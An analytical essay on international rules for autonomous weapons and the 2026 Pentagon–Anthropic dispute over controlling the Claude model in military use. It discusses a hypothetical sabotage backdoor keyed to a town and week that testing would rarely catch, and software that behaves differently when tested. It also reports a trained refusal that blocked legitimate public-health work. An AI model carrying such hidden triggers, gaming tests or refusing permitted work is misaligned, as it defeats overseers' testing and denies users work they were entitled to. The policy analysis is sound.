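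For other targets, the ICRC wants to allow only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target, but it may have let them off and picked up schoolchildren by the time the weapon arrives. A tank is much less likely to become civilian in that time. Earlier drafts included the restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not. It would considerably limit what an army could attack with these weapons, because many of the things an army needs to destroy, including ordinary lorries full of ammunition, are military only because of how they are used.

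### China's unacceptable weapons

China's definition of a forbidden autonomous weapon includes the lack of an off-switch. Its 2022 working paper for the expert group lists five features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout the task, nobody can terminate them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

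The paper seems to treat a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five features, and a ban on those terms would cover almost nothing. A developer could avoid the ban by adding a stop button, even one that worked only within a kilometre of the launcher. No army has much reason to build a weapon that kills regardless of target and cannot be stopped by any means, so China would give up little by accepting such a ban.

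The paper's "acceptable" category is much stricter because humans must be able to suspend these weapons at any time. A munition that flies beyond radio range fails that test, as does any drone whose link an enemy can jam. Most of the disputed weapons therefore fall between China's two categories, and the paper does not settle what states may do with them.

### The American and Russian positions, and the September text

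The United States and Russia both oppose an immediate treaty, for somewhat different reasons. The United States prefers voluntary norms, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia contends that existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on the last day of the expert talks that the two countries' opposition had put any agreement in doubt.

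The group adopted a final report by consensus that day, 4 September 2026, but only after heavy cuts. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the two countries forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected. 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese news agency report on the same investigation, adds that the cuts included requirements for weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and for users to consider ethics. The US and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

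The deletion of "predictable" and "reliable" matters most for the operating envelope. The July draft had applied those words to how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, and a state would have needed test evidence to show compliance. Neither account lists the deactivation clause among the deletions, but that does not prove the December wording survived.

The 2023 Pentagon directive contains several provisions similar to those the American diplomats wanted to remove, as 谭 also notes. This suggests that Washington objected less to the standards themselves than to other countries having a say in them. It may also have wanted to avoid committing itself while it rewrote the directive.

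The final report also changed its description of the weapons it covers. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the new description as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that only sends data to a missile battery.

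Sari argues that the looser wording could cover a network in which one sensor finds a target, a server checks it and the nearest weapon attacks. The parts may change from one attack to the next, so it may not be clear in advance which of them make up the "system". That makes it hard to decide what to test before use and what to switch off in an emergency.

The description also depends on what a weapon can do rather than what its designers intended, according to the chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. A drone whose operator always picks the target could therefore count as autonomous if a change of setting would let it select targets without the operator. The Pentagon's exemption from senior review, by contrast, depends on how designers intend a weapon to function.

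Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report understated the progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's 128 parties had to decide the next step at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

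On Saturday 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and states will not decide whether the instrument is binding until it has been drafted.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate shrank. On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. It became a "protocol", then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty, but Jurist reports the same outcome and also names the United States and Russia as the main opponents.

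Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both assessments are reasonable. The group now has a mandate to draft an instrument, whereas its previous mandate covered only the "elements" of one, but any single state can still prevent the instrument from becoming law.

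Supporters of a treaty have other routes. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that a majority of the CCW's parties, 65 or more, could call a negotiating conference open to all states. That would avoid a veto on starting talks, although the conference might still have to adopt a protocol by consensus. States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for mines. A treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the countries most likely to use these weapons, but the Ottawa Convention had the same weakness and most countries still gave up anti-personnel mines.

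### Whether the mine rule could be copied

If states did want numbers, some limits would suit them much better than others. The table gives invented rules for a loitering munition.

| Limit | Possible rule | Evidence needed | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | At most 1 in 1,000 munitions can still attack an hour after launch | 2,995 timers without a failure | Whom the munition attacks during the hour |
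| Area | At most 1 in 1,000 flights leaves the permitted area | 2,995 flights without a failure, including some with false satellite signals | Kinds of interference that testers did not try |
| Stop order | At least 99 per cent of orders take effect within 5 seconds | 299 orders without a failure, over a working link | How often the link works in war |
| Target | At most 1 in 1,000 attacks hits a civilian object | Thousands of attacks in each kind of place where the munition may fight | New surroundings, decoys and traffic |

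The time limit is the closest match to the mine rule. Timers from one production line are nearly identical, and only a few conditions, such as temperature, vibration and age, affect them much. Testers could run 3,000 one-hour timers at once and have the results in an hour.

Target choice is different because the result depends on the surroundings as well as the weapon. Software that mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank could satisfy the last rule in a desert but badly violate it in a town, and no amount of desert testing would reveal this.

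A treaty could instead limit the share of civilian vehicles that the software mislabels, since that share does not depend on how many civilian vehicles are present. But it still changes with the light, the camera angle and the local makes of lorry, so states would have to agree on a standard set of test images and keep it secret from developers.

A rule that copied only the time limit would have the same main weakness as the mine rule. If an army launched 10,000 munitions, the first rule in the table would allow at most 10 to remain able to attack after an hour. But if each munition had a 1 per cent chance of attacking something civilian during that hour, there would be about 100 such attacks, none of which would break the rule.

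A munition also has more chances than a mine to hit the wrong target. A mine threatens whoever steps on a few square metres of ground, while a munition flying at 150 kilometres an hour with a view one kilometre wide can search 150 square kilometres in an hour. A time limit for such a munition would have to be far shorter than 30 days, and the weapon would also need an area limit.

### The case for numbers and the case against

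The best argument for numerical limits is that others can demonstrate when a state has broken them. Two governments can disagree indefinitely about whether a weapon was under "context-appropriate" control, but if the limit was one hour and the warhead was still live three hours after launch, the weapon broke the rule. Engineers can also design to a number. A timer can meet its limit under jamming, with no operator and no satellite signal, so a time limit would help even with the weapons that are hardest to supervise. The mine rule shows that even an imperfect limit can achieve a lot, since it cuts the permitted danger over ten years by a factor of 86.

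The best argument against numerical limits is that they can make a weapon seem acceptable without making it safe. A manufacturer could advertise a munition as treaty-compliant because its timer worked, even if its software could not distinguish tanks from tractors. A single limit would also not suit every place, because an hour of searching may be reasonable over empty ocean but reckless over a city. Negotiators would therefore probably settle on the most permissive figure that any large military power needed, and commanders might then treat that figure as normal. Governments that banned anti-personnel mines after trying to regulate them had similar objections.

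The objections are strongest against a treaty that contains only numerical limits. Limits on time, and on how quickly a weapon stops when ordered to over a working link, would be worth having because engineers can meet and test them, but they cannot replace rules about targets. For weapons that attack people, a ban like the one the ICRC proposes would be easier to state than an acceptable error rate, and harder to evade. For weapons that attack objects, a list of permitted targets such as warships and radars would reduce how many judgements the software has to make, although it would not show that the software makes the remaining ones correctly.

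### Checking compliance when behaviour lies in software

Even the mine rule depends largely on trust. Parties to Amended Protocol II submit annual reports and meet to discuss them, but no inspectors test their mines. The December draft for autonomous weapons similarly asks states to investigate possible violations internally and encourages them to exchange practices on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

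Inspections would work well for weapon features that stay fixed. If a state had secretly removed the time limit from 5 per cent of its 10,000 munitions, inspectors who picked 60 at random and could reliably recognise an altered one would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if the limit existed only in software, the state could install the lawful version before an inspection and replace it afterwards.

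A cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, would make this harder. It is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different code. A state could deposit the hash of its approved software without revealing the software, and inspectors could check that a munition carried the same version. They would need to read the munition's memory with equipment that both sides trusted, because a munition running different software could be programmed to report the approved hash. A match would prove only that the software had not changed, not that it behaved lawfully. An army that updated its software every week would also need to deposit a new hash each time.

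Inspectors could also watch the weapon fly on a test range, but software can behave differently during a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and reduce their pollution only during it. A munition could likewise be programmed to detect a test range by its coordinates and stay within its area limit only there.

A more dependable method is to build the limit into hardware, as mine designers did. The electronic fuze could have its own small battery, separate from the flight computer, that ran down irreversibly about an hour after launch, so no software update could extend the limit. Inspectors could start 299 randomly selected fuzes and confirm that none could fire after the time limit, which would show that at most about 1 per cent of the stock broke the rule. The state could still change the fuzes later, but replacing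 10,000 of them is slower and easier to detect than copying a file. This method would work for limits on time but not on the choice of target.

Evidence collected after an attack could reveal some violations that inspections miss. A treaty could require each weapon to keep a tamper-evident record of its launch time, position, target and any orders to stop. But the state that owned the weapon would usually hold the record, and would have little reason to publish it if it proved a violation. Its enemy might recover the wreckage instead, as Ukrainian investigators did after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. That drone's software was unencrypted, but developers who knew their code could prove a treaty violation would probably encrypt it.

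## Who may disable a commercial AI model in military use

Most off-switch rules assume that the armed force using a weapon also controls its software. That control is less certain with large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which their developers train, license and periodically replace. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether the company could limit the military's use of Claude and whether it could switch the model off.

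### From a contract term to two lawsuits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how their relationship with its developer, Anthropic, broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

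On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the term. If the company refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could compromise government systems, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day, and the formal decision followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the Pentagon's risk assessment, emailed Amodei a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

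Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Judge Lin blocked the designation under that law on 26 March and set it aside on 27 August, ruling that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

The other law, passed in 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under that law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the management of military AI during a war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

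The appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The majority disagreed with Lin about motive, holding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. It noted that the Pentagon had taken no action against Anthropic during its two years of public advocacy, according to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

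On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. At the start of December, the Pentagon could apparently still exclude Claude under the 2018 law, although Lin had struck down the other designation.

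### Four kinds of control over one model

The dispute involved four kinds of control that its participants often treated as one. Suppose the Army runs a company's language model on a server to help direct 12 armed drones. The model reads the drones' sensor reports and proposes targets, and an officer approves each attack before the model sends the order. The officer then changes a setting so that the model can order attacks without approval.

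- **A contractual limit** forbids this use, but does not physically prevent it. The company can sue or end the contract if it finds out.
- **A trained refusal** is behaviour that the company gave the model before delivery. The model declines to order an attack without human approval, and the drones keep circling. Nobody at the company has to do anything that night.
- **A vendor's cut-off** lets the company block access to the model. It would stop the forbidden attacks, but also everything else the model was doing for the unit.
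- **A commander's stop** lets the officer halt the model and order the drones to break off their attacks.

Anthropic's contract banned the use of Claude for autonomous warfare, but Lin found that the company could not enforce the ban technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude's commercial version has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. The government version has only a monitor that assigns risk scores to users' prompts, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

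In 2025, the commercial version of Anthropic's model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its technology suppliers to fix the problem, and Lin saw no evidence of malice. The case shows that a trained refusal can block legitimate work without anyone intending it, and that the user may need the vendor's help to remove it.

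### What NSPM-11 removes and requires

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the Pentagon's autonomy directive. Section 2(c) directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or to disable, degrade or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

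It is unclear whether those last words apply to every item in the list or only to modifying a system. If they apply only to modifying, a company is barred from keeping a cut-off even when the government wants one, for example to disable a copy of the model on a server that the enemy has captured. The White House's *Fact Sheet* supports the first, more flexible reading, because it describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system without prior approval.

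Section 2(c) is about capability, so a company's promise not to use its cut-off is not enough. A contract can make it unlawful for engineers to block access, but they could still do it. Removing the capability means running the model on computers that the vendor can't reach. If a commercial cloud provider owns those computers, it is also a "commercial entity" that can switch them off. An adversary can also jam radio signals, so nobody can fully meet section 2(c) for a model that communicates with its drones by radio.

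In the example of the 12 drones, section 2(c) affects the four kinds of control differently.

| Control | Effect of section 2(c) |
|---|---|
| Contractual limit | Not mentioned, although the January policy aims to remove such limits. A right to suspend the model after a breach would probably conflict with section 2(c). |
| Trained refusal | Probably allowed if the government knows about it and approves. Adding one secretly in an update would be forbidden. |
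| Vendor's cut-off | Removed, at least if the vendor could use it without approval |
| Commander's stop | Required only in general terms, as part of "controllability" |

The memorandum's definition of controllability requires monitoring and "corrective action", but does not specify who must be able to act or how fast. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reads the standard as requiring a "severable" system. Even so, the officer's ability to stop the drones in time depends on the Pentagon's autonomy directive, not on the memorandum.

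A trained refusal can conflict with the memorandum's requirement for robustness, which covers performance outside the intended operating conditions. If the model was trained only on tanks in open fields and its drones arrive over a town, declining to propose targets may be the safest response, but a tester who counted completed tasks would record it as a failure.

The memorandum also requires steerability, the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives. With a closed commercial model, this largely means retraining, which usually only the vendor can do. The Pentagon therefore has to let the vendor change the model while preventing changes the Pentagon has not approved. If the vendor discovers that its latest version mistakes ambulances for missile launchers, it can warn the Pentagon but cannot withdraw the model on its own. Approval may take time, and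 the memorandum sets no deadline for the Pentagon to respond.

Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. They can end a contract "for default", when a company fails to meet its obligations, or "for convenience", when the government no longer wants the contract. One service failure would probably not count as a pattern. It is less clear whether insisting on a usage limit in every negotiation would, because such a limit does not by itself let a company disable anything.

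Agency heads may waive termination for up to a year where national security requires it, for reasons such as urgent operations or testing. They must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The clause does not specify whether they can renew a waiver. Under a waiver, a unit could depend for a year on a model that its supplier can still disable.

### The government's case

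The government's first argument concerns the chain of command. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as writing that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

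The main evidence for a veto is Michael's own account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. A phone call would be far too slow in a missile attack, when a crew may have a minute to decide. But Lin described the proposal as an offer to relax the bans, not a demand to approve ordinary operations.

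The second argument is that a model must be available in war. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. Michael wrote that the executive's questions raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

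The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. This argument applies even if the vendor never uses that control, because a commander who is unsure whether a model will work may have to plan without it.

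Attackers could also exploit a vendor's ability to cut off a model. If an employee can block access, so can a hacker who steals that employee's credentials, and every unit using the model could lose it at the same moment. This is the strongest argument for section 2(c) because it applies even if the Pentagon trusts the vendor and the vendor has accepted all of its terms.

### The company's case, and critics of both sides

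Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. In his public refusal, Amodei called some uses "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Anthropic was in effect claiming that autonomous attacks lie outside Claude's operating envelope. A manufacturer is well placed to know this because it has seen how its models fail. But a manufacturer's warning usually leaves the decision to the user, and Anthropic wanted a ban. The Pentagon could also test the claim by measuring Claude's errors on a specific task.

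Besides raising concerns about reliability, Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". It also argued that existing law was not written for surveillance with AI. Better models would eventually resolve the reliability objection, but not the other two.

The Council on Foreign Relations asks whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should set the limits on military use. "Any lawful use" leaves much of that decision to the executive, because autonomous weapons are not banned under the Pentagon's own directive, which it can rewrite. A company's ban is open to criticism too, because voters did not choose the company and the Pentagon can turn to a competitor. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks.

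EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the memorandum kept its predecessor's language on human accountability but dropped the multi-layered reviews before deployment. The government has thus taken more control from vendors while removing some of the checks on its own use of AI.

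The designation itself has critics. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress had different threats in mind when it passed the 2018 law. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting from the September ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority accepted the Pentagon's wish for a "clean break" because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

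### Whether the military can control a model by itself

The best public evidence on whether Anthropic can disable Claude is a sworn declaration by its head of public-sector work, who states that the company only supplies the model and cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the government offered no evidence against it despite having an equally strong interest in disproving it. Michael warned on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates, and government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

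In this kind of deployment, the vendor apparently had no cut-off of the kind NSPM-11 forbids. The law firm Jones Walker had suggested that if the appeals court agreed with Lin on this point, the technical case for the designation would fail. The majority upheld the designation anyway, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version and that the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber".

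The user can turn off a model on its own computers by stopping the program or disconnecting the server. After Trump's order, the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The Pentagon gave its own organisations 180 days. Turning a model off is quick, but replacing it can take months, and a commander with no replacement may hesitate to turn it off. The models in these cases were mostly used as office tools. In the example, stopping the server would not recall an attack order that a drone had already received, so the officer would also need a working link to the drones.

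The Pentagon could probably also roll back to a Claude model it has already tested, if it keeps the old file and the right to use it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic replaces it with a newly trained one instead of modifying it. Rolling back protects against a bad update but not against a fault in both versions, and the older model gradually falls behind newer ones.

Before approving a new version of a model, the Pentagon and cloud providers test it independently. Testers can find ordinary faults much more easily than deliberate sabotage. Suppose a saboteur trains a model to give false answers whenever a prompt mentions one particular town out of 10,000. Testers who try 3,000 prompts, each naming one of those towns at random, have about a 26 per cent chance of triggering the fault. If the prompt must also mention one particular week of the year, and the testers choose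 the week at random too, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent.

At a hearing on 30 July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them adequately, according to Fortune (2026). This is a reasonable concern about sabotage, but it applies to every vendor. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The concern also supports Anthropic's argument about reliability, because if the Pentagon cannot evaluate a model well enough to rule out sabotage, it will also struggle to show that the model can safely choose targets alone.

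The user has more control over what a model can do than over how it behaves internally. In the example, the Army could put a simple program between the model and the drones that passes on an attack order only if it carries an officer's approval code and a location inside the permitted area. This is run-time assurance applied to a language model, and the Army could implement it without the vendor's help. The program would enforce the same rule as the contractual limit, but only as long as the Army chose to keep it. It could not determine whether the target the officer approved was lawful.

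An open model, whose files anyone can download and retrain, gives the user still more control. NSPM-11 encourages agencies to adapt such models, and a military that did so could remove a trained refusal without asking anyone. It would also have to find and correct faults itself, which is otherwise the vendor's job. Whether the military retrains an open model or switches to another company's model, it needs to run new tests, because the old tests were run on a different system.
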